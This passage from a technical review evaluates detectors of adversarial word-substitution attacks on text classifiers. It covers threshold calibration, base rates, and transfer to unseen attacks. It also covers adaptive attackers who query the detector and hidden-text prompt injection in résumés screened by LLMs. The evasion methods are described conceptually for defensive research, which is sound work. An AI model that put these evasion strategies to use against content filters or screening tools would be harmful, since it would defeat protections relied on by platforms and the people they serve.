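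The clean documents used to set the threshold must also resemble those the detector will check. Even then, the false-alarm rate can differ slightly from the target. Mozes and colleagues' 10% thresholds flagged 9.3% of clean test reviews on IMDB and 11.4% of clean test sentences on SST-2. At a target of 0.1%, random variation alone could cause much larger relative errors.

Detectors that score segments need even more data if developers check each segment's false positive rate separately. Suppose a document has 50 independent segments and the false positive rate for the whole document must stay below 0.1%. Each segment can then have a rate of only about 0.002%, and confirming that takes about 150,000 clean segments without a false alarm. Three thousand documents would supply that many, but segments by the same author are not independent evidence. If each of the 50 positions has its own threshold,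 for example because opening sentences tend to score higher, each position needs 150,000 segments, which requires 150,000 documents. It is simpler to run the full detector on whole documents and count how many it flags.

### Thresholds for different lengths

Using a single threshold for all documents can produce far more false positives on long documents than on short ones. In the earlier statistical model, a detector that uses the largest token score needs a threshold of 3.28 to flag 5% of clean 100-token reviews. The same threshold flags 40% of clean 1,000-token reviews, because each has ten times as many tokens that could exceed it. If half of the reviews are short and half are long, a threshold that flags 5% of all clean reviews flags about 1% of the short ones and 9% of the long ones. The overall rate looks acceptable, but most of the false positives fall on people who write long reviews.

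Averaging the token scores has the opposite effect, because an average over fewer tokens varies more by chance. A threshold that flags 5% of clean long reviews flags 30% of clean short ones. A threshold that flags 5% of clean short reviews almost never flags a long review, even one with five edits.

A fixed threshold can fail even when the detector's ranking is nearly perfect. This happened in the email test in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, where the detector flagged every clean 2,000-word email. A higher threshold for long emails would have prevented most of these false alarms.

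Developers can sort clean documents into length bands and choose a threshold for each band. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, they could take 10,000 clean documents of 800 to 1,200 tokens and use the tenth-highest score. Even then, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%. Five such bands would need 50,000 documents. Narrower bands match lengths more closely but need more documents, so developers may prefer to fit a smooth curve that gives a threshold for each length.

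Even when the false positive rate is the same for long and short reviews, the largest-score detector misses more five-edit attacks on the long ones. Lowering the threshold for long reviews would catch more attacks but bring back the extra false alarms.

RTD-Guard masks five tokens and uses the same default threshold for short and long texts. Five tokens are about 11% of a 44-token text but only 3% of a 161-token one, so masking may affect clean short texts more strongly than clean long ones. The published results do not break down false positives by length.

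### How often real documents are altered

Published rates of adversarial word substitution in real traffic are hard to find. Yoo and colleagues mention the "sparsity of adversarial samples in the real world" but give no figure.

The closest measurements concern hidden text in job applications. Some applicants add words in white or tiny letters, which software can read but recruiters don't notice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained only data, such as lists of skills, and no instructions to the AI system.

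Zhang and colleagues consider 1% a conservative estimate. To look for missed cases, they examined 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had classified as clean, and found no hidden text. By the rule of three, this shows only that the detectors missed hidden text in fewer than about 3% of such résumés. That could still be about 1,800 résumés, on top of the roughly 720 real cases among those flagged in the same sample, so the true rate in that sample could be as high as 4%.

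Other estimates vary widely. The staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). The hiring platform Greenhouse put the figure at 1% of applications, The Independent reported, but 41% of US job seekers in a Greenhouse report admitted using hidden text, according to Fortune (2025). With a detector like RTD-Guard at the 10% threshold, 9% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 1%, and 52% at a base rate of 10%.

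Base rates also change over time. In one of the two collections that Zhang and colleagues studied, the rate was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The number of manipulated résumés can rise while the rate falls. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports a sevenfold increase in that number between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the rate in the other collection fell from around 1.5% to 1.0%, because the total number of résumés grew faster.

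None of these figures gives a base rate for word substitutions. Anyone can paste white text into a résumé, whereas an attack like TextFooler needs special software and many queries to the target model. But someone trying to get past an abuse filter may alter every post.

The résumé study also tested three existing prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptArmor found only seven of the 100, with a precision of 58.3%, and PromptGuard found five, with a precision of 45.5%. At those precisions, each wrongly flagged only about 0.05% of the clean résumés. DataSentinel found 87, but its precision was 0.9%, slightly worse than the 1% it would have had by flagging every résumé. The researchers attribute the poor results partly to length, because a short hidden passage can get lost in a long résumé. The detectors were also designed mainly to find instructions,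 and hidden lists of skills look like ordinary résumé text.

### When a weak flag is still useful

A precision of 1% is far too low for deleting reviews or banning their authors, but it may be good enough for choosing which reviews to check. If one review in 1,000 is altered, a moderator finds about ten attacks per 1,000 reviews flagged by RTD-Guard, compared with one per 1,000 reviews chosen at random. Only about one unflagged review in 60,000 is altered, so the site can skip the unflagged 90% with little risk.

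An automatic second check can reduce the false alarms further. Suppose it catches 90% of the altered reviews that reach it and flags 1% of the clean ones. Out of a million reviews, the first detector passes on 985 altered and 99,900 clean ones. The second flags about 887 of the altered reviews and 999 of the clean ones, which raises precision to 47%. This gain depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. If the second tends to repeat the first one's mistakes and flags 10% of the clean reviews it receives, precision is only 8%.

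Zhang and colleagues' main detector first uses simple rules to select about 2% of résumés, based on tiny letters, text that matches its background and similar signs. A language model then reads only the suspicious passages and classifies them as deliberately hidden or not. The detector's precision is 86.1%, at an average cost of $0.0001 per résumé. A method that compares the whole text with images of the pages is more precise, at 92.7%, but costs 134 times as much. Word substitutions are harder to screen for because they leave no visual signs.

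The second step can also be to repair the flagged text. Dong and colleagues found that between 21% and 26% of the texts their detector flagged were clean, depending on the target, and relied on the repair step to handle these mistakes. They call this share the false positive rate, but it is one minus the precision and would be much higher if attacks were rare. The harm would still be limited if the repair rarely changed a clean text's label, and FGWS's replacements barely affected accuracy on clean IMDB reviews.

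A site can also wait for more evidence before it acts, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes for security alarms. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker who alters every post, and RTD-Guard flags three posts in a row from the same account. If its errors on different posts are independent, the three flags multiply the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by 9.85³, or about 956, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 49%. But a writer with an unusual style may trigger false alarms repeatedly, so three flags from one account can be much weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

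## Detectors facing attacks they were not trained on

Most published detection rates come from tests in which the researchers chose the attack. A real attacker may alter a different kind of text, use a program the detector's developers never tried, or check edits against the detector before posting them. These situations need separate tests, on a new dataset, a new attack method and an adaptive attacker, because a detector that handles new texts well may still fail against someone trying to evade it.

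### New texts and new target classifiers

Tuck and Verma tested how well GPS, their detector, which masks influential words, works under new conditions. They compared it with two other detectors that use the target classifier's internals. TextShield combines four neural networks that process gradient-based measures of word importance. Its code was unavailable, so they rebuilt it from the published description. The sharpness detector measures how much a small change to the input can raise the target's loss (its measure of error) and compares the result with a fixed threshold.

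The table gives F1 scores. For the tests with new texts, the training data contained TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug attacks on RoBERTa. The tests with new targets used all three attacks and all three collections.

| Trained on | Tested on | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.913 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.878 | 0.806 | 0.755 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 0.902 | 0.822 | 0.886 |
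| IMDB | Yelp | 0.855 | 0.848 | 0.765 |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 0.886 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| RoBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.852 | 0.813 | 0.841 |
| DeBERTa | RoBERTa | 0.880 | 0.798 | 0.774 |

The effect of changing the training data is clearest when we compare detectors on the same test texts. On IMDB, GPS scores 0.902 after training on IMDB and 0.878 after training on Yelp, a drop of 0.024. The sharpness detector's score drops by 0.131 in the same comparison, probably because a threshold that suits one collection is wrong for another.

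This comparison also gives a reason to doubt one of Tuck and Verma's conclusions. GPS's score rises from 0.852 to 0.880 when they train it on attacks against DeBERTa and test it on attacks against RoBERTa. They suggest that DeBERTa, the larger model, provides richer patterns to learn from. But GPS scores 0.886 on the RoBERTa attacks when they train it on those attacks, so the RoBERTa attacks may simply be easier to detect.

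The new-text tests provide little evidence about the effect of length, because they compare only two collections of reviews. Tuck and Verma did not train detectors on short AG News items and test them on long reviews, or the reverse. The result for WDR, which removes words one at a time, gives some reason for concern. After training on IMDB reviews, it wrongly flagged roughly a third of clean short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

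### Training on one attack and testing on another

For attack shift, Tuck and Verma trained each detector on one attack method, using Yelp and IMDB reviews, and tested it on the others.

| Trained on | Tested on | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | TextFooler | 0.904 | 0.841 | 0.829 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.839 | 0.794 | 0.839 |
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.915 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
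| BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack | 0.844 | 0.807 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.862 | 0.815 | 0.836 |
| DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug | 0.943 | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.649 | 0.729 | 0.839 |

After training on TextFooler, GPS does slightly better on DeepWordBug (0.915) than on TextFooler itself (0.904). After training on DeepWordBug, its score falls from 0.943 on that attack to 0.649 on BERT-Attack. A detector that flagged every text in a balanced test would score 0.667, though GPS probably makes different kinds of errors. If it flagged 5% of clean texts, a score of 0.649 would mean it caught about half of the altered ones.

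TextShield also does worst when trained on DeepWordBug and tested on BERT-Attack, but its performance drops less. The sharpness detector's scores hardly depend on the training attack. It uses the altered texts mainly to set a threshold, which seems to work for all three attacks.

Tuck and Verma's explanation is that detectors trained on stronger attacks also work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. They call DeepWordBug the weakest of the three attacks because detectors catch it most easily. A detection threshold could produce this pattern. A detector trained on conspicuous edits can use a high threshold and still catch nearly all of them, but subtler edits may fall below it. A detector trained on subtle edits needs a lower threshold, which conspicuous edits easily exceed.

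We can estimate how much this could explain with a simple calculation. Suppose that GPS gives each text a single normally distributed score, that altered texts have a higher mean, and that training puts the threshold halfway between the two means. We choose the means to match the F1 scores GPS gets when it trains on the attack it faces, which are 0.943 on DeepWordBug and 0.844 on BERT-Attack. Using the DeepWordBug threshold on BERT-Attack then gives an F1 score of 0.78, and using the BERT-Attack threshold on DeepWordBug gives 0.92. The measured scores are 0.649 and 0.862. The threshold explanation gets the direction of the asymmetry right but accounts for only about a third of the loss on BERT-Attack.

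The rest may depend on the kind of change an attack makes. DeepWordBug produces misspellings, while TextFooler and BERT-Attack substitute real words. BERT-Attack is harder to detect than TextFooler, yet GPS scores 0.839 on it after training on TextFooler, almost the same as the 0.844 it scores after training on BERT-Attack itself. If only the difficulty of detection mattered, training on TextFooler should have lowered the score more.

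GPS also seems to detect misspellings in a different way. For each attack, Tuck and Verma checked whether detection was more accurate when the method for choosing words to mask ranked the edited words higher. The correlation was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, but DeepWordBug showed none (−0.10). On IMDB reviews with RoBERTa as the target, masking random words detected DeepWordBug with an accuracy of 0.936, but BERT-Attack with an accuracy of only 0.741. A detector trained on DeepWordBug may therefore learn that altered texts are generally unstable, without learning the finer patterns around edited words that help detect BERT-Attack.

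The difference between misspellings and real words doesn't explain everything either. GPS scores 0.875 on TextFooler whether it trains on BERT-Attack or on DeepWordBug. A better test would compare a word-level and a character-level attack that are equally hard to detect. It would also report the AUC, to show whether the detector still ranks altered texts above clean ones and only needs a new threshold.

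The number of edits can also differ from the number in training, even if the attacker uses the same program. The detector in the earlier statistical model averages the scores of 1,000 tokens. If it trains on reviews with 50 edits at m = 3 and puts its threshold halfway between the clean and altered averages, it catches over 99% of such attacks but only 3% of attacks with five edits. A threshold set to flag 5% of clean texts would catch 12% of the five-edit attacks, so dilution causes most of the difficulty, but training on heavily edited texts makes it worse.

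### Leaving one attack out

Training on several attacks should help, because the detector can't rely on patterns specific to one attack. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, tested this with an early version of TCAB, the collection of 1.5 million altered texts. They trained detectors on clean texts and texts altered by all but one attack, then measured how well the detectors separated clean texts from those altered by the remaining attack. The detectors used BERT's representation of the text, features of the wording, and features of the target classifier, RoBERTa.

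The table gives balanced accuracy, first for a linear classifier, then for an ensemble of decision trees. The average lengths are for the published TCAB collection.

| Collection (average words) | Pruthi (%) | FasterGenetic (%) | VIPER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (14) | 93.3 / 98.3 | 92.7 / 98.0 | 97.0 / 95.2 |
| Climate change (17) | 79.1 / 80.7 | 80.7 / 84.6 | 85.7 / 82.9 |
| SST-2 (19) | 75.3 / 86.7 | 79.7 / 92.7 | 74.2 / 88.2 |
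| Civil Comments (51) | 75.6 / 80.6 | 75.0 / 81.5 | 75.2 / 66.1 |
| Wikipedia (68) | 84.9 / 89.0 | 84.0 / 91.8 | 88.9 / 87.9 |
| IMDB (231) | 75.2 / 69.3 | 89.5 / 82.6 | 66.4 / 87.4 |

The linear classifier averages 82% and the trees average 86%, so the detectors learned something that carries over to new attacks. But the results are uneven. On IMDB reviews altered by VIPER, which uses look-alike letters, the two classifiers differ by 21 points even though they use the same features. Testing only the trees on IMDB would not reveal that the linear classifier fails there, or that the trees fail on Civil Comments.

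The IMDB results are the most relevant to long texts. When the training data included all the attacks and RoBERTa was the target, the best TCAB detector reached 97.3% accuracy on IMDB, its highest on any collection. In the tests with held-out attacks, the trees average 80% on IMDB, lower than on any collection except Civil Comments. The TCAB detector also fine-tuned BERT, which could account for some of the gap, but much of the apparent ease of detecting attacks on long reviews may have come from training on the same attacks.

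Pruthi, a typing-error attack, is the closest of the three to a few edits in a long document because by default it changes at most one word per text. The trees detect it least accurately in the long IMDB reviews, at 69.3%, compared with 86.7% in the short SST-2 phrases. This is only weak evidence that longer text dilutes the signal from an edit, because the linear classifier scores about 75% on both datasets.

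These tests may also make a new attack look easier to detect than it is. FasterGenetic is closely related to two other genetic-algorithm attacks in the training data, and Pruthi's typing errors resemble the edits of DeepWordBug and TextBugger. Detectors can also still rely on shortcuts, because on Wikipedia and Civil Comments the altered texts are mostly toxic and the clean ones mostly aren't, whichever attack the researchers leave out. Novelty doesn't explain every error, though, since Xie and colleagues found FasterGenetic and Pruthi among the hardest attacks to detect even with examples of them in the training data.

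They also held out one target model at a time. Detectors trained on attacks against two models averaged 85% to 87% on attacks against the third, about the same as on held-out attacks.

Mosca and colleagues tested WDR more strictly by training it only on PWWS attacks and then applying it to other attacks. Its false alarms on AG News rose sharply in the test with BAE, but the clean items probably differed too, so the change of attack may not be the only cause.

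### Attackers who use public tools

Unfamiliar attacks may matter less if few attackers use them. Xie and colleagues argue that many attackers will choose whatever is most convenient, such as a public program, over writing their own. Defenders can run the same programs and train on the results. Attackers who rely on these programs also have fewer working attacks to choose from. Of the 16 attacks in TextAttack and 13 in OpenAttack, only 12 consistently fooled the targets without crashing.

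This premise supports attack identification, the task of working out which program altered a text. If many accounts post texts altered by the same program, the accounts may belong to one coordinated campaign. A single text often gives too little evidence to tell similar programs apart, but a group of messages from one account gives more.

Asthana and colleagues define the task with a finite set of known attacks, plus a "clean" label. Such a classifier must either label text altered by a new attack as clean or attribute it to the wrong attack program. Xie and colleagues suggest that text matching no known attack could point to a more sophisticated attacker, but the classifier would need an "unknown" label to flag such text. It would also need a threshold for assigning that label, with the same risk of false alarms as any other detector.

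An attacker can produce attacks a detector wasn't trained on by making a small change to an existing method. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues prevented PWWS from reusing substitutions, the performance of trained text-only detectors fell almost to chance on IMDB, though the detectors also had less training data. An attacker could also make much of a detector's training useless with little effort by swapping the synonym list in a public program.

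### Detectors trained on no attacks

Some detectors use no attack-specific training. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) describes one called RS&V. It makes 25 copies of a text, replaces many of the words in each copy with random synonyms and adds up the target classifier's scores for all the copies. If the combined scores favour a different label from the one the classifier gave the original text, RS&V flags the text and uses the new label.

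The idea is that an attacker's substitutions work together, so random changes are likely to break their effect, while a clean text contains enough evidence to keep its label. In each copy, the detector replaces 60% of the eligible words for news items and 80% for IMDB reviews, leaving the most common words alone. Because the number of replacements grows with the length of the text, any particular edit is no less likely to be replaced in a long document. With BERT as the target, the detector's F1 score (out of 100) averaged 96.5 on IMDB and 92.1 on AG News across five attacks.

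A detector that needs no examples of altered text still depends on an assumption about what altered text is like. The table lists the assumptions behind five such detectors and the kinds of edit that would violate them.

| Detector | Assumption about altered texts | Edits that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The wording is unusually surprising | Fluent substitutes |
| FGWS | Rare words are responsible for the label | Common substitutes |
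| RTD-Guard | The influential edits look out of place | Influential words that fit the context |
| RDE | The hidden representation is unusual for its label | Edits that make the representation typical |
| RS&V | Random synonyms change the label back | Edits whose effect survives rewording |

*Con-Detect* presents another unsupervised detector, based on the observation that altered texts generally have higher cumulative contribution scores than clean ones. An attack that spread its influence more evenly might not produce higher scores, but the attacker would then need to find many words that each contribute a little.

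Developers may also use attacks to choose settings, as Mozes and colleagues did when they selected FGWS's frequency threshold with a simple synonym attack. Detectors developed without altered texts still need suitable clean ones. RDE has to estimate what typical representations look like, and perplexity-based detection needs a threshold that fits the genre.

The weak points of these detectors are at least easier to predict. FGWS looks for rare words, so it should do worse against BAE, and it does. A trained discriminator may rely on a pattern that its developers don't recognise until an attack without that pattern gets through. But a predictable weakness is also easier for an attacker to exploit.

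### Attackers who take the detector into account

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that could query the detector as well as the target, using AG News items and a small convolutional network as the target. When five standard attacks queried only the target, FGWS kept the classifier's average accuracy at 77%. When they also queried the detector, accuracy fell to 48%, only slightly better than the result of just under 40% with no defence. Accuracy probably fell because the attacks switched to common words, which FGWS doesn't check.

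RS&V held up much better, averaging 85% accuracy, compared with 86% when the attacks did not account for it. Because it makes random choices, it can give different answers for the same text, so an attack program has trouble telling whether an edit helped. An attacker could try to average out the randomness by submitting each version several times, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test. Their result shows that RS&V resists standard search methods, but not how well it would resist an attack designed for it.

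In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the published image detectors they examined, mainly by changing the attack's objective to search for an image that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Liu and colleagues note that LID, the image detector they adapted to text, was vulnerable to a later attack on images, and they suggest investigating whether the same is true for text.

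Evading a detector is harder with text than with images in one respect: an attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, but a word usually has only a few plausible substitutes. Even fewer of those will also evade the detector, so the attacker may need to change more words or give up on some texts. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not how many words their adaptive attacks changed. A detector that could not stop such attacks might still force the attacker to make enough edits for readers to notice.

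A long document gives the attacker more usable words to choose from. Suppose 2% of words have a substitute that moves the target classifier towards the wrong label without triggering the detector. A 100-word review then contains two such words on average, and a 1,000-word review contains 20. The longer review may also need more edits to change its label, but the attacker has many more options for making them.

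### What robust detection would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detection and classification are closely connected when the attacker can choose any edit within a limit, even though detection seems easier because a detector only has to recognise tampering, not work out the correct label.

Consider a target classifier and a detector working together. They are robust at distance k for a text if they meet two conditions:

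- They accept the clean text and give it the correct label.
- For every version with at most k changes, they either give the correct label or flag the text.

We can use this pair to build a classifier that always returns a label and is robust at distance k/2. Given a text z, the classifier searches all versions of z with at most k/2 changes, picks any version that the detector accepts, and returns the target's label for that version.

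To see why this works, suppose an attacker made z from a clean text x with at most k/2 changes. The search will find at least one acceptable version, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. If the search picks another version, w, then w is at most k/2 changes from z and therefore at most k changes from x. The detector accepted w, so by the second condition its label must be correct.

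The new classifier fails on at most the same share of texts as the original pair. The pair's failures include clean texts that the detector wrongly flags, so a detector with a 10% false positive rate can guarantee at most 90% accuracy for the new classifier.

If a system is robust to any five word substitutions, then there exists a classifier robust to any two (half of five, rounded down), whether the document has 100 words or 1,000. A system robust to any single substitution implies nothing new, because half of one rounds down to zero.

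The search is usually impractical. If every word has 50 possible substitutes, there are about 12 million ways to change exactly two words in a 100-word review and 1.2 billion in a 1,000-word review. Tramèr's result is therefore mainly a check on claims about detectors. If the implied classifier would be far more robust than any that researchers have built, the detector probably has weaknesses that its tests missed. Tramèr applied this check to 13 detectors for images and found that the claims for 11 implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art.

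When applied to text, the limit must cover only substitutions that preserve meaning. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" differ by one word, but both are ordinary reviews, and no system can accept the second as a genuine negative review while also treating it as an altered version of the first. The proof works if words belong to fixed groups of interchangeable synonyms, so that two successive substitutions never leave the group. Real synonyms do not always form such groups, since "porcelain" can replace "China" in a sentence about plates but not in one about trade.

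The result concerns every possible edit within the limit. It doesn't rule out a detector that catches nearly all the output of today's public attack programs. Most tests of text detectors measure only how much of that output they catch.

### Text rewritten by language models

Attackers can now ask a language model to rephrase a whole message. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, quote an example in which "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today". The second sentence has no spelling errors for a checker to correct, and no single word is out of place. Perplexity-based detection missed most of the rewritten messages in Sultana and colleagues' tests.

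None of the transfer tests of GPS, RS&V or the TCAB detectors includes such rewrites. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who rephrased IMDB reviews by translating them into other languages and back. Their two detectors, trained and tested on the same kind of rephrasing, reached 91% and 95% accuracy. A language-model score was no better than guessing.

The rephrased reviews also misled other classifiers. Liu and colleagues attacked one BERT model and then gave the altered reviews to a second, trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The second model correctly classified 70% of the reviews with word substitutions but only 18% of the rephrased ones. For RoBERTa, the figures were 87% and 32%. Some of the rephrasings may have changed the opinion in the review. If they didn't, the errors they caused must depend less on one model's weaknesses than those caused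 by word substitutions, and a detector that looks for labels close to changing back might miss the rephrased reviews.

Chai and colleagues defend against attacks by having a language model paraphrase each incoming message several times. They use a classifier to estimate the probability that each version, including the original, is harmful, then average the estimates. Suppose an altered threat scores only 0.1, but nine paraphrases score 0.9 each. The average is 0.82, so the message is labelled harmful. Here dilution helps the defender, because one misleading version has little effect on the average of ten. The method needs no examples of the attack, but it assumes that the paraphrases preserve the meaning and that the classifier classifies them correctly. It corrects the label without determining whether anyone tampered with the text.

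### Scoring a detector by its worst attack

Chai and colleagues propose measuring a defence's generalizability by its lowest performance against any attack, and its accuracy by its average performance across all attacks. Their system is designed to detect harmful content, but the same measures apply to a discriminator.

The argument for the minimum is that attackers can choose which program to use. If a detector stops nine of ten programs, people whose posts keep getting blocked have a reason to try the one it misses, and others can copy whoever succeeds. The detector's average over all ten then describes a mix of attacks it will soon stop facing.

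Comparing minimum scores instead of averages can change which detector looks best. In Tuck and Verma's tests, GPS averages 0.886 across the three attacks when trained on TextFooler, 0.860 when trained on BERT-Attack and 0.822 when trained on DeepWordBug. Its minimum scores are 0.839, 0.844 and 0.649 respectively, so training on BERT-Attack is slightly better by that measure. The sharpness detector never scores below 0.829, so it is a much safer choice than GPS trained on DeepWordBug if the attacker might switch to BERT-Attack.

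An average is more useful when a site knows which attacks it receives and has reason to think they won't change much. Suppose 90% of attacks come from DeepWordBug and 5% from each of the other two programs. GPS then averages 0.925 after training on DeepWordBug and 0.911 after training on TextFooler. Choosing by the minimum would mean accepting more errors every day to guard against a rare attack. The minimum can also reflect a small or unlucky sample, or an attack that succeeds only by turning texts into nonsense.

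Such a site could use the average score to choose its detector and monitor the worst score in case attackers change their methods. But researchers can only calculate the worst score over attacks they have tried. Testing another attack can lower that score but never raise it, so the worst published score is an upper limit on how well the detector would do against the most effective attack.
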